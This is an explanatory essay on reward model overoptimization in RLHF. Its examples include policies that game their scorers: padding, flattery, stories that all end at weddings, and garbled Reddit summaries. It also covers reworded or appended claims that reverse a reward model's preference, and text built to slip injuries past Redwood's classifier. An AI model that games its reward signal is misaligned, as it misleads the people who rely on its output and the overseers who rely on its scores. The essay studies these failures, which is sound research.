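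Human evaluators made more mistakes when judging the trained model's programs than the starting model's, even though they spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Many began by looking for code likely to fail on unusual inputs, such as an index that runs past the end of a list, but the trained model made fewer errors of that kind. In the reading task, evaluators also more often said they were 100% confident in an answer that was wrong. Fluency, consistency and a lack of common mistakes are reasonable signs of quality in human work, but they become less reliable once training has rewarded a model for them.

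Probes, which are small classifiers that read a network's internal activity, did not help either. They had been very good at catching a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger. But a similar probe did little better than chance at identifying the wrong programs from Wen and colleagues' trained model. The deliberately trained model may have had a distinctive internal state when it wrote bad code, while Wen and colleagues' model may have made mistakes without any such state.

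Some checks are possible when text looks ordinary. A reader can search the passage for a quotation to see whether it was invented, and can run a program that passed five easy tests on the other twenty-nine. Asking someone to explain a joke, or to put a literary sentence into plain words, often reveals that it has no meaning when asking for a rating would not. These checks take longer than ordinary reading, so a developer with many thousands of responses will want to give them to an LLM judge. That may be safe for running tests or searching for quotations, but a judge that rates the Realm of Snacks highly is a poor choice for deciding whether a joke makes sense.

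## When does high-scoring text stop looking human?

Nearly all the exploitative text described so far was readable, even when it was false or pointless. Researchers have also obtained much stranger text in three ways, and what we can conclude from it depends on the method. They trained a policy heavily against the scorer, sampled many responses from a model not trained against the scorer and kept the highest-scoring one, or searched the scorer directly by testing text that no language model had offered as an answer.

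A search can find a high-scoring string that no policy would write. Training rewards only the responses a policy produces, and most training runs never come near such a string. The string therefore exposes an error in the scorer, but text from a trained policy shows which errors training can reach.

### How the true score rises and falls

Few researchers can afford to have people judge a policy's text at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model. They called it the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model chose between the two responses in each of 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those choices. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked the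 scores that the proxy and the gold model gave its text.

Some runs used PPO to train the policy, mostly without a KL penalty. Others used best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell.

Two simple formulas fit the gold score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and set the starting model's average gold score to zero. Then:

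Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α represents the gain from moving away from the starting model, and β represents a loss that grows with distance. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it returns to zero at about 2.7 times its peak distance. Past the zero point in either case, the policy is worse by the gold model's standard than it was before optimization.

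With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at d = 2 and falls back to zero at d = 4. The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak corresponds to picking the response the proxy scores highest out of about 150. At d = 4, the pick is from about 24 million responses and would be no better than a typical single response.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores held up for longer. A larger policy gained less from optimization but peaked at almost the same KL divergence. More preference data also helped, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for its effect.

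The reinforcement-learning formula also fits some methods that train a policy on preference data without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that it fits win rates judged by GPT-4 well. A quadratic curve in d fit about equally well, so the general shape is more reliable than the exact equation.

Random noise in the proxy can't easily explain the decline. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, selecting high scorers would partly select for lucky noise, so the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it wouldn't fall. For example, if the gold score and the noise were both normally distributed and varied equally, a response 2 points above average on the proxy would be expected to score 1 point above average on the gold model.

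Gao and colleagues think the gold score falls mainly because optimization produces text unlike the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may learn that longer is always better, and optimization will lengthen answers past the point where this is true. The gold score can therefore fall just because answers are too long, and the curve doesn't measure whether a reader would find the text strange.

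The paper prints one set of answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The researchers obtained them by selection, using a starting model with 1.2 billion parameters and a proxy with 12 million.

| Responses to choose from | Highest-scoring answer, in summary | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about whether mussels and clams stay moist | −0.19 | −0.52 |
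| 3 | A pipe is having trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something full of holes is used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado full of sharp debris | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole, which lets water in and damages vehicles | 0.95 | 0.55 |

With only a few dozen answers to score, the proxy already ranked a wrong answer above the right one. The answers it scored highest in larger samples are also wrong but fluent, as expected, because the starting model wrote them all. The gold model makes errors too, since it scored the pothole answer above the sponge answer, and the curves can't show any errors it shares with the proxy.

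### Ordinary wording that reverses a preference

Researchers can also find scoring errors by searching ordinary sentences. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) defines preference instability as a case where a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, but reverses the ranking after someone rewords both without changing which one people would prefer.

In one example, a user says they feel much better when they get drunk. The better response suggests deep breathing or mindfulness instead of alcohol. In the worse one, the chatbot says it is glad the user enjoys drinking and asks how they feel when they don't drink. The researchers had GPT-4o reword both responses slightly, and the reward model then scored the worse one higher. Both reworded versions read like normal chatbot replies.

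Two further tests used cruder changes. In the first, the researchers added a warning to a correct answer about the signing of the Declaration of Independence, and ended a wrong answer with a statement that it was helpful and safe. The reward model switched to the wrong answer. A policy could learn to add such a statement, although these researchers did not train one. The second test used a reward model trained on deliberately corrupted data, so that one meaningless word in the prompt reversed its choices. An honest developer's reward model would not normally have that flaw.

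The published examples are successful attacks, so they don't show how often a random change of wording would reverse a choice, but they show that a reward model can fail on text very close to its training data. A successful attack therefore doesn't by itself show that the text the model scores highest is strange.

### Every story ends at a wedding

In the next case, the text came from a policy trained against a reward model. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 LessWrong post, repeats an anecdote from Paul Christiano about his time at OpenAI. Staff there accidentally overoptimized a GPT policy against a model that scored text for positive sentiment. The policy apparently learned that wedding parties were the most positive thing words can describe. Whatever the prompt, its continuation ended up describing one.

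The move to the wedding usually made sense within the story, but in at least one case the policy cut the story off with a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding party.

A reader who saw only one story would notice little wrong with it. A wedding party is cheerful, so the high sentiment score may even have been accurate. The failure is visible only across many stories. The same was true of the goblins in ChatGPT, but they were decoration in answers about something else, whereas the wedding replaced the plot. If one kind of ending scores highest and nothing else restrains the policy, writing any other kind would only lower its reward.

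The story is second-hand, and the post includes no samples. The policy's prompts all came from a collection of fiction, so nobody knows whether it would also have steered other prompts, such as a tax question, towards weddings. As far as Christiano knew, OpenAI did not investigate the behaviour further. The scorer measured sentiment, a much narrower target than people's overall preference between two responses.

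Most of the post concerns a different model, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which gave nearly the same answer to many odd questions. Asked whether bugs are real, it usually replied that there was no one answer. The post originally attributed this to RLHF, but its author later heard from several credible sources that OpenAI had not trained the model that way. Evidently, some other training method can also make a model repetitive.

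### The over-trained summaries

An appendix to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) includes samples from a heavily over-trained policy. The researchers used PPO to train policies to summarise Reddit posts. Their main policies worked well, and people preferred the larger one's summaries to human-written ones about 65% of the time, even after the researchers adjusted for length.

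In a separate test, they trained policies against an earlier reward model, varying the KL penalty to change the amount of optimization. People preferred the summaries from the lightly optimized policies to those from the starting model. With more optimization, people's approval fell further and further below what the reward model predicted. Eventually the relationship reversed, and people liked higher-scoring summaries less.

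The appendix shows eight summaries from the most heavily trained policy beside human-written ones. In one of the original posts, a 28-year-old man in San Jose says he would like to learn gymnastics. The policy's summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", continues with a complaint about damage to his fitness, and ends with an insult and a plea for help.

The other seven follow almost the same pattern. All eight contain "negatively effecting", three question marks in a row, the word "dumbass", "pls" and some misspelled form of "thoughtwise". Six mention a compromise that somebody has already tried or offered.

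Much of this pattern suits the task. More than half of the posts in the dataset came from a forum about relationships, and a typical post describes what someone keeps doing, what the writer has tried, how it is affecting them and what they want to know. The policy had learned wording that fits almost any such post into one or two lines. Even the slang resembles Reddit's. The misspellings are harder to explain, since "postponees" saves no space and raters are very unlikely to have preferred summaries because they contained "thoghtwise".

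Summaries that follow this pattern also get the facts wrong. In one human-written summary, a man's girlfriend hides what she does on social networks, but in the policy's version she is obsessively snooping through someone's belongings. The policy also turns a person who lost their job almost a year ago and can't find the motivation to look for another into a lazy "kid" who cites medical reasons. Yet a reward model of the same size from this project was good at detecting who did what in ordinary summaries. It scored the original summary above a version with the people's roles swapped 92.9% of the time.

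These samples are close to the border between mundane and alien output. A reader can usually tell which post a summary belongs to, and the sentences have a subject, a complaint and a request. But exaggerating the habits of a good summariser wouldn't produce this text, because some of the details have no connection with good summaries.

The policy's KL divergence from the starting model was about 250, so on a logarithmic average it was around 10^108 times as likely as the starting model to write its summaries. Best-of-n sampling could never have found them. With the penalty that the researchers used for their main policies (β = 0.05), a divergence of 250 would have reduced the reward by 12.5 points.

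Reports of trained policies writing complete nonsense are more informal. The gibberish from the LessWrong joke experiment is a weak example of exploitation, since gibberish is a fair answer to a request for something unfunny. The repeated rare tokens that Lambert warns about would be a clearer example.

### Violent passages that a classifier rated as safe

Scott Alexander's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* describes how Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to build a scorer that nobody could fool. Redwood wanted a language model to continue action stories without anyone getting hurt. It fine-tuned GPT-Neo, an open model, on fan fiction, mostly about Alex Rider. People then labelled thousands of continuations by whether they described an injury, and Redwood trained a classifier on those labels to estimate the probability that a continuation described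 one.

The classifier learned from labels on single texts and predicts one narrow property, so it is not a reward model. But Redwood used it much as Gao and colleagues used their proxy in best-of-n sampling. The language model wrote many continuations, and the classifier picked out those with an estimated probability of injury below 0.8%.

In one example, the scene involved a nuclear bomb, and the only continuation that passed was an author's note in which the writer says this is their first fan fiction. Such notes are common on fan-fiction sites and hardly ever violent. The selected text looked entirely human, but it met the target by abandoning the story.

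Redwood also paid people to look for the classifier's mistakes by finding continuations that clearly described an injury but that the classifier rated as safe. These examples therefore come from a deliberate search, not from a policy. Some are graceful. In one, a man sits in his fireplace and lets the flames lap at his flesh, and the classifier put the chance of injury at 0.1%. Alexander admits that he nearly missed the injury himself.

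Other successful passages are bizarre. Several open with a gentle romantic scene. Then a character's eyes or knees explode, and he recites a string of phrases that read like search-engine spam before he dies. The classifier rated one of these passages at 0.04%. Alexander guesses that the passage resembles so many other kinds of writing that the single violent clause hardly affects the rating.

Some errors looked more like poor comprehension. In one prompt, Jackie has to press a button before a timer runs out or a crate will crush her legs, and the continuation says only that the timer ran out. The classifier missed the implied injury. A more capable network might avoid that mistake without help, but it isn't obvious that it would also avoid the error with the exploding knees.

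Redwood collected about 6,000 of these examples and retrained the classifier on them. People could still find new mistakes afterwards, but it took them an average of 26 minutes each instead of 13.

The search counted a text as a success only if people could recognise the injury in it, which limits what it can show about how strange high-scoring text can get. It would have missed text that no reader could understand, even if the classifier rated plenty of it as perfectly safe.

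### A policy trained to find errors

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to do a similar job, writing responses that one reward model scores highly and a second scores very low. When two reward models disagree that sharply, at least one must be wrong. The researchers compared the disagreement on each response with the usual disagreement on responses from the starting model, and treated a standard score above 1.96 as significantly high. They aimed to collect such responses and use them to train a better reward model.

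Although this text comes from training, it should be interpreted like the text found by search. The researchers reward the policy for producing text that the second reward model scores low, which no chatbot developer would do. An ordinary policy can raise its score with an answer that both reward models score highly, but this policy is trained to avoid such answers.

The method also misses any error the two reward models share, such as those Eisenstein and colleagues found. Nor can we tell from a disagreement whether the text is peculiar, since two reward models could disagree as much about a fluent answer with a false date as about a page of symbols.

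### Scoring every possible one-word answer

For very short responses, researchers can find the highest-scoring text by scoring every possibility. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) did this for ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. It used the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the response, without using a policy to generate any responses. The vocabulary contains about 128,000 tokens in Llama 3 and 256,000 in Gemma, including word fragments, emojis, text in other alphabets and pieces of computer code.

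The paper compares two models from one developer in detail. The one built on Gemma scored "LOVE" highest, followed closely by "felicity", "wonder", "hope" and "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. The one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest, followed by words such as "life", "connection", "imagination" and "opportunity". A few of these are unusual choices, but people would recognise every one as an answer to the question.

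The lowest scores are less reassuring. The Gemma-based model put slurs and words for murder and sexual violence at the bottom, with "pathologist" not far above them. The Llama-based model gave most of its lowest scores to fragments of code, but "homosexuals" scored lower than nearly all of them. Christian and colleagues suspect that words for minority groups appeared mostly in rejected responses during training, and that the reward models therefore learned to penalise the words themselves. Riggs and Brinkmann had found the same kind of shortcut with web addresses.

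To compare the ten reward models with people, the researchers had the models score more than 7,000 items from a website where visitors choose which of two items they rank higher. The items included people, objects and ideas. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It averaged 0.55 between reward models, which means two of them agreed on about 78% of pairs. Between reward models and people it averaged 0.29, which means they agreed on about 65%.

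Five of the ten reward models ranked "Unconditional love" first. One ranked "Sports bra" first, and another ranked *Gödel, Escher, Bach* first, a book about mathematics, art and music. The site's visitors ranked the universe first, while the models ranked it around 320th on average. The visitors are volunteers who don't represent the public, which may explain some of the gap, but it can't explain why the models' rankings differ from one another.

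A vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows about 65 billion two-token responses, and longer responses are even more numerous. Christian and colleagues therefore used the Gemma-based model to look for high-scoring strings without trying every possibility. On the original question, "LOVE" alone scored about 4.6. It scored about 9.0 with the asterisks that mark bold text around it, which fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that other scorers gave higher scores to bold text.

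The highest-scoring sentence-length strings were no longer grammatical, and many contained emojis. One of the highest-scoring answers to "What is the best thing ever?" reads like a greeting card with its words shuffled, with praise for authentic love, a mention of beautiful imperfections, and cheers to a friend at the end. High-scoring answers to the question about the worst thing ever contained emphatic claims that the matter was subjective, and one ended with a statement that the response wins.

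A person would not write these high-scoring strings but would still roughly understand them. Most of the incomprehensible strings, made up of code fragments and stray symbols, came from the search for the lowest scores. This is evidence against the idea that a reward model's highest-scoring text must be meaningless to people. But the researchers tried only a tiny fraction of the possible strings and tested longer ones on only one small reward model, so stranger text with a higher score may exist.

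These strings also differ from what language models write in practice. Christian and colleagues found that common words such as "The" and "A" dominated the most probable one-word answers from models already trained on rewards, though they caution that a different prompt might have produced better answers. The reward models had a slight preference for common words, with eight of the ten giving higher scores to more frequent words on the original question. In five of them, the preference remained after the researchers accounted for how positive the words were.

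## Why does exploitation usually stay close to human writing?

Policies trained against reward models have rarely produced text as strange as the strings people find by searching a reward model directly. Even the heavily over-trained summariser produced complaints that a reader could match to the original posts.

There are four plausible explanations, and more than one may be true. The policy may never generate strange text. If it does, the KL penalty may outweigh the reward, or the reward model may score the text poorly. Developers may also scrap the run before outsiders see the text.

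### Training uses the policy's own text

Training can only reward responses the policy writes. If the starting model has one chance in 10^40 of writing a certain kind of nonsense, a run of a billion responses will almost certainly contain none of it, even if it would have scored very high. A habit that already appears in one response in a thousand gives training plenty of examples to reward, and if its frequency doubles ten times, nearly every response will have it.

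Training is *on-policy* when the policy learns from its own current responses. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested how far such training moves a model without a KL penalty. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. Some copies learned by imitating example answers, while others learned by GRPO from a reward that depended only on whether the answer was right. Both methods could reach similar accuracy on a new task, but the copies trained by imitation lost much more of their ability on older, unrelated tests. The copies trained by GRPO stayed closer to the original model.

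In a toy experiment that helps explain this, a small network had to respond to an even digit with any even digit and to an odd digit with any odd digit, so many different sets of answers were correct. Reinforcement learning tended to settle on correct answers close to the network's original behavior. When researchers calculated the closest correct answers and trained a network to imitate them, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. Closeness to the original model therefore protects earlier abilities, and on-policy training is one way to achieve it.

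*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes the effect to on-policy data rather than to choices such as a KL penalty. Having the model imitate examples it wrote before training began did not preserve enough of its abilities, but using fresh examples from each pass through the data helped substantially.

Both papers measured forgetting, not readability. *RL's Razor* also used rewards that reach their maximum once an answer is correct, whereas a reward model's score has no upper limit, so slightly stranger text may always score slightly higher. Small steps add up because each round samples from the current policy, not the starting model. The over-trained summariser reached a KL divergence of about 250 this way, and its odd misspellings may have begun as rare accidents that scored well.

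Some evidence also comes from reward models. When Singhal and colleagues removed the KL penalty, the policies still won slightly more than half of their comparisons with the starting model, so most of the text can't have been gibberish.

### The price of improbable text

The KL penalty adds a second obstacle, and a simple formula describes the best policy under it. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation. Under the best policy, moving a little probability from one text to another can't raise the average score minus the penalty. This requires the score minus β × ln(new probability / starting probability) to be the same for every text. Solving for the new probability gives:

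new probability = starting probability × exp(score / β) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It cancels when we compare two kinds of text, A and B, as *GARDO* (2025) does for image generators:

new A / new B = (starting A / starting B) × exp((score A − score B) / β)

Suppose the starting model writes verbose answers with probability 10^-2, and they score 2. It writes a class of nonsense with probability 10^-40, and the nonsense scores 10. The nonsense starts out 10^38 times less likely than the verbose answers, or about e^87.5 times. Its 8-point lead in score multiplies its probability relative to the verbose answers by e^(8/β). It becomes more likely than they are only if 8/β is greater than 87.5, which means β must be below about 0.09.

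| β | Boost to nonsense from its higher score | Which class leads | Size of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | e^40 | Verbose answers | About e^47, or 10^20 to 10^21 |
| 0.1 | e^80 | Verbose answers | About 1,800 |
| 0.08 | e^100 | Nonsense | About 270,000 |
| 0.05 | e^160 | Nonsense | About e^72, or 10^31 to 10^32 |

The example compares classes of answers because any particular long answer is improbable. If an answer had 100 tokens, each with a 40% chance, the whole answer would have a probability of about 10^-40. Verbose answers have a combined probability of 1% because there are so many of them.

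The same penalty barely restrains verbosity. Suppose the starting model's other answers are plain and score 0. At β = 0.2, the best policy gives verbose answers 99.6% of the probability, up from 1%, while the probability of the nonsense remains negligible. A 2-point bonus easily outweighs the penalty for a hundredfold increase in probability, but a 10-point bonus doesn't outweigh the penalty for a 10^40-fold increase. This is one reason to expect exploitation to exaggerate things the starting model already does.

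The effect of β depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. A value of β that works with one reward model may be much too weak for another. Lambert notes that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL divergence, though training may need more steps to reach that divergence.

Real training may also fail to find the optimum. At β = 0.05, nonsense is by far the best choice, but a policy that starts with a 10^-40 chance of writing it may never do so. To reach it, the policy would need a series of intermediate texts, each likely enough to appear and each scoring higher than the last.

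Training can instead collapse onto a few outputs. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses rewards that mark each output as valid or invalid. The ideal policy would keep the starting model's variety among valid outputs, but a network may be unable to represent that distribution exactly, and can much more easily learn to write one valid output token by token. So when β is small, training tends to keep reducing variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this pressure to maximising average reward, which a KL penalty opposes only if developers tune it carefully. A collapsed policy can still be readable, like the one whose stories all ended at weddings.

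### When the penalty need not protect quality

In the invented example, nonsense was extremely improbable, and the reward model overrated it only moderately. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens if some errors are far larger. It treats the reward model's score as a response's true quality plus an error, and considers how often the starting model's responses have very large errors.

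A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding a value x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. It is *light-tailed* if that chance falls at least exponentially fast. The normal distribution is light-tailed, and financial returns are a common heavy-tailed example.

With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can get a huge average score by very rarely writing enormously overrated responses. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³ (these numbers are also invented). A policy that writes responses with errors above 1,000 just 1% of the time raises its average score by at least about 10 points, at a KL divergence of only 0.15. If it instead writes responses with errors above a million once in 100,000 times, the gain is at least as large, but the KL divergence drops to about 0.0003. With an exponential tail, where the chance is e^-x, both policies would have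 a KL divergence of about 10, so making the overrated responses rarer and more extreme wouldn't reduce it.

Kwa and colleagues prove the general result that if errors are heavy-tailed and quality is light-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model, while its average quality is no better than that model's. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. A large KL penalty can't exclude such policies, because their divergence is so small.

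The proof shows that these policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed β, the score and the KL divergence would more likely rise together, and quality might rise too. They worry more about developers who cap the KL divergence or keep adjusting β to hold it near a target. Once the KL divergence reaches the cap or target, the policy can raise its score further by making its rare errors more extreme, which lowers quality elsewhere.

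They also created the problem deliberately by training a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with PPO. The reward was another model's score, treated as the true quality, plus a heavy-tailed bonus based on how often "the" appeared. They adjusted the KL penalty throughout training to keep the divergence near a target. Midway through, the text was still reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later, "the" filled the responses and the reward passed a billion. This policy could easily reach nonsense because it already wrote "the" often and each extra one increased the reward. Limiting the size of rewards, which some developers do, would have prevented this.

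A more encouraging theorem applies to light-tailed errors. If they are independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the best policy's quality grow without limit. In simulations of best-of-n sampling, quality kept rising with n when errors were normally distributed, but with most of the heavy-tailed distributions tested, it rose and then fell, typically after n reached a few hundred.

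The independence assumption is hard to satisfy. A reward model could judge very good and very bad answers perfectly but make large random errors about middling ones. Its errors would average zero at every level of quality, yet its highest scores would go to middling answers. Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence probably explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, though they can't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors.

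To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model built on Pythia. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from Llama 2 7B-chat were roughly normal, so they looked light-tailed. The Pythia model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were also roughly normal, while Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous.

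Samples rarely contain extreme cases, so the researchers also searched for strings that Starling would score highly. The best one scored about 2.24, compared with an average of about −0.33 for Llama's responses, but Llama had about one chance in 10^582 of writing it. A policy that wrote this string 1% of the time would raise its average score by 0.026 at a KL divergence of 13.35. With β at 0.05, the penalty would be about 0.67, far more than the gain. At the same KL divergence, a policy could instead make every response score as high on Starling as the best of about 630,000 Llama responses.

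This evidence about those two models is reassuring, but it doesn't establish that their errors are light-tailed. The researchers measured the score, not the error, and their search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings. Light tails also wouldn't be enough if the errors depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

### A scorer that starts from human text

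The reward model itself may be part of the remaining explanation. Because it starts out as a network that predicts human text, it can represent politeness, lists, doubt and insults before it is trained on any ratings. Training on preference data then changes how much each of these affects the reward. In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs suggests that a reward model mostly reuses features from pretraining, though he calls this an unsubstantiated hypothesis.

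If he is right, the errors should usually concern things people recognise, like the misplaced "Thank you. No problem!" He also found features that seemed to track whether a response stayed on topic and used correct grammar. Others lowered the score when the assistant repeated itself, by a lot for exact repetition and a little for paraphrase. A reward model with such features would tend to give a low score to a page of one repeated token, so training would discourage that kind of nonsense even without a KL penalty.

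There is stronger evidence that pretraining affects the scores. For example, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* reports differences between Llama and Gemma reward models that were inherited from their pretrained models. The preference for common words that Christian and colleagues found was most widespread when they asked for the worst thing ever in one word, appearing in eight of the ten models even after they accounted for how positive each word was. They suggest that some of the pretrained network's information about which words are common may leak into the score.

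Their searches also found text related to the meaning of the question. The highest-scoring short answers they found for the worst thing ever included "regret" and "despair", with asterisks attached. A search for a high score that started from a row of x's led to the shuffled greeting card about authentic love, and a search for a low score that started from words such as "LOVE", "bliss" and "hope" led to fragments of computer code. No policy or KL penalty kept these searches close to ordinary writing, so the themes must have come from the reward model.

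The preference for familiar text may also come from raters. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reviews evidence that LLM judges favour text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it, and that raters also favour familiar text in human preference data. This preference is partly sensible, because improbable text is often defective. For example, making a model choose less likely words increases incoherence more than novelty.

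But a general preference for familiar text can have exceptions, and optimization searches for them. OpenAI's models rated Heilig's string about the eschaton highly even though hardly anyone would write it. Starling's best string was also unlike ordinary writing, since Llama gave its tokens an average probability of about one in 24,000. Even an error that follows a human concept can produce peculiar text if the score keeps rising as the text contains more of that concept.

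### The runs that developers stop

The public mostly sees policies that someone has chosen to release. During training, developers read samples and watch the KL divergence, and Lambert says a very large value can indicate a bug or a broken model. If a policy starts repeating one token, they can stop the run, raise the penalty or go back to an earlier version, as agg did in the joke experiment. They have little reason to announce the failure.

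Developers can also retrain the reward model on comparisons of the policy's latest responses. A rater who sees a page of symbols will probably choose the other response, so the next reward model will have labels for that kind of failure. Redwood's classifier became harder to fool after retraining on its mistakes, although people could still fool it.

Readable failures get past these checks much more easily. OpenAI's testers let the flattering update through, and replies that mentioned goblins entered the data for later training. If half of all overoptimized runs ended in gibberish and developers discarded all of those runs, outsiders would still see mostly flattery, lists and verbal tics.

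Nobody has published a count of abandoned runs, so the size of this effect is unknown. It can't be the whole explanation, because Stiennon and colleagues over-trained policies on purpose and published samples that were still mostly intelligible.

### The scorer's optimum and the search for it

Suppose someone could look up the highest-scoring text of any length without training a policy. The starting model's habits, a KL penalty and a cautious developer would then have no effect on the text. Only the third explanation, that a reward model's errors tend to follow human concepts, would still give a reason to expect the text to be readable.

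On-policy training and the decision to stop a run affect only which texts the policy reaches and which ones the public sees. The KL penalty changes the optimum of the whole training procedure. None of the three changes which text the reward model scores highest. In the invented example, nonsense scores 10 whatever β is, but it becomes the best choice for the policy only when β falls below 0.09.

Readable text from trained policies is weak evidence about which text the reward model scores highest, because the search and the penalty could be enough to keep the text readable. Direct searches for the highest-scoring text are better evidence, but researchers have completed them only for one-token answers.

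## Does the tiny-smiles argument need optima that people cannot recognise?

Whether padding, flattery and goblins count for or against Yudkowsky depends on what he predicted, and readers of the same essay disagree about that. Some think he predicted that machines would pursue worthless imitations of what we want, while others think he meant things no person would have thought of. A padded answer fits the first prediction fairly well and the second badly.

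### Worthless or strange

On the *value reading*, a machine will produce whatever fits its learned concept most easily, and the result will lack what made the concept worth having. Everyone can see that a molecular smiley face depicts a smile, but nobody is happy, and that is a problem whether or not people recognise the shape.

On the *strangeness reading*, the machine learned a concept with different boundaries from ours, so the best examples of that concept are things people would not have thought of and might not recognise.

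*Magical Categories* gives some support to each. Yudkowsky mentions a realistic tiny sculpture of a human face, and a tiny agent with an astronomically high number on its happiness counter. People would recognise both, as they would a face wired into a permanent smile. But a writer has to choose examples that readers can picture, so these don't show that he expected the real outcome to be so easy to picture. He also says that under Hibbard's 2004 revision, the machine would mass-produce things "similar-in-its-conceptspace" to programmers saying yes. That means similar by the machine's own measure, and things alike by that measure may look nothing alike to us.

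A commenter on the essay makes a related point about apples, which are red, are products of evolution and are traded. A machine that had seen only apples could group them with fire engines, horses or company shares, and nothing about the apples would make one grouping correct.

The argument's conclusion does not need optima that people can't recognise. The disaster requires only the value reading. In the story of the permanent smiles, Yudkowsky gives the machine a perfect concept of a smile, and the outcome is still terrible.

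The value reading is hard to test, though, because it predicts little beyond a gap between score and quality, which hardly anyone disputes. Yudkowsky's more controversial claim is that a machine can't learn the boundary of a human concept from labelled examples. If that is true and the machine's own biases are unlike ours, we should expect strange optima.

"Worthless" is also stronger than "worse", and the products below differ in how much of the intended value remains as well as in how recognisable they are.

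| Product | What people recognise it as | What remains of the intended value |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular smiley face | A drawing of a smile | Nothing |
| Face wired into a permanent smile | A human smile | Nothing, and the person suffers |
| Padded answer about freezing rice | An answer to the question | The "yes", without the time limit |
| Praise for a bad business plan | Encouragement | A pleasant moment, perhaps at great cost |
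| Over-trained summary of a Reddit post | A complaint about roughly the right post | Some of the facts |
| A page of the word "the" | Nothing | Nothing |

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* gives a good match for the molecular smiley face. In it, a reward model switched to preferring a wrong answer after researchers added a sentence claiming that the answer was helpful and safe. That sentence stands in for help much as a drawing of a smile stands in for happiness. Anyone can read it, but it doesn't help someone who needs the right answer. Padding is a poorer match because a padded answer still answers the question.

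### Ice cream and unforeseen tastes

In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Yudkowsky also explains the problem with an analogy to ice cream. He treats natural selection as a training process that selected people only for inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, how many copies of their genes they and their relatives passed on). High-calorie food was correlated with fitness in the environment where people evolved, but people ended up preferring ice cream, which did not exist there. Ice cream resembles the sugar, salt and fat that used to be scarce, although a manufacturer can now replace the sugar with allulose, a sweetener with very few calories.

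His comment also mentions micronutrients. Our ancestors' diet reliably supplied plenty, so people didn't need to develop a taste for them, and ice cream can lack them and still appeal to us. The same thing can happen with preference data. If both responses in every pair are written in complete sentences, a reward model can't learn from the raters' choices that complete sentences matter. If it still scores them higher, that must come from pretraining.

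The strangeness reading makes two predictions, that the optimum will be *unforeseen* and that it will be *unrecognisable*. Ice cream illustrates the difference. Someone who knew only what people ate a hundred thousand years ago would probably not have predicted it, but after one spoonful they would see why people like it. The evidence from text also supports the first prediction much more than the second. Nobody predicted that a playful personality would fill ChatGPT's answers with goblins, that a policy trained for positive sentiment would end its stories at weddings, or that a summariser would write "thoghtwise", but readers could make sense of nearly all of this text.

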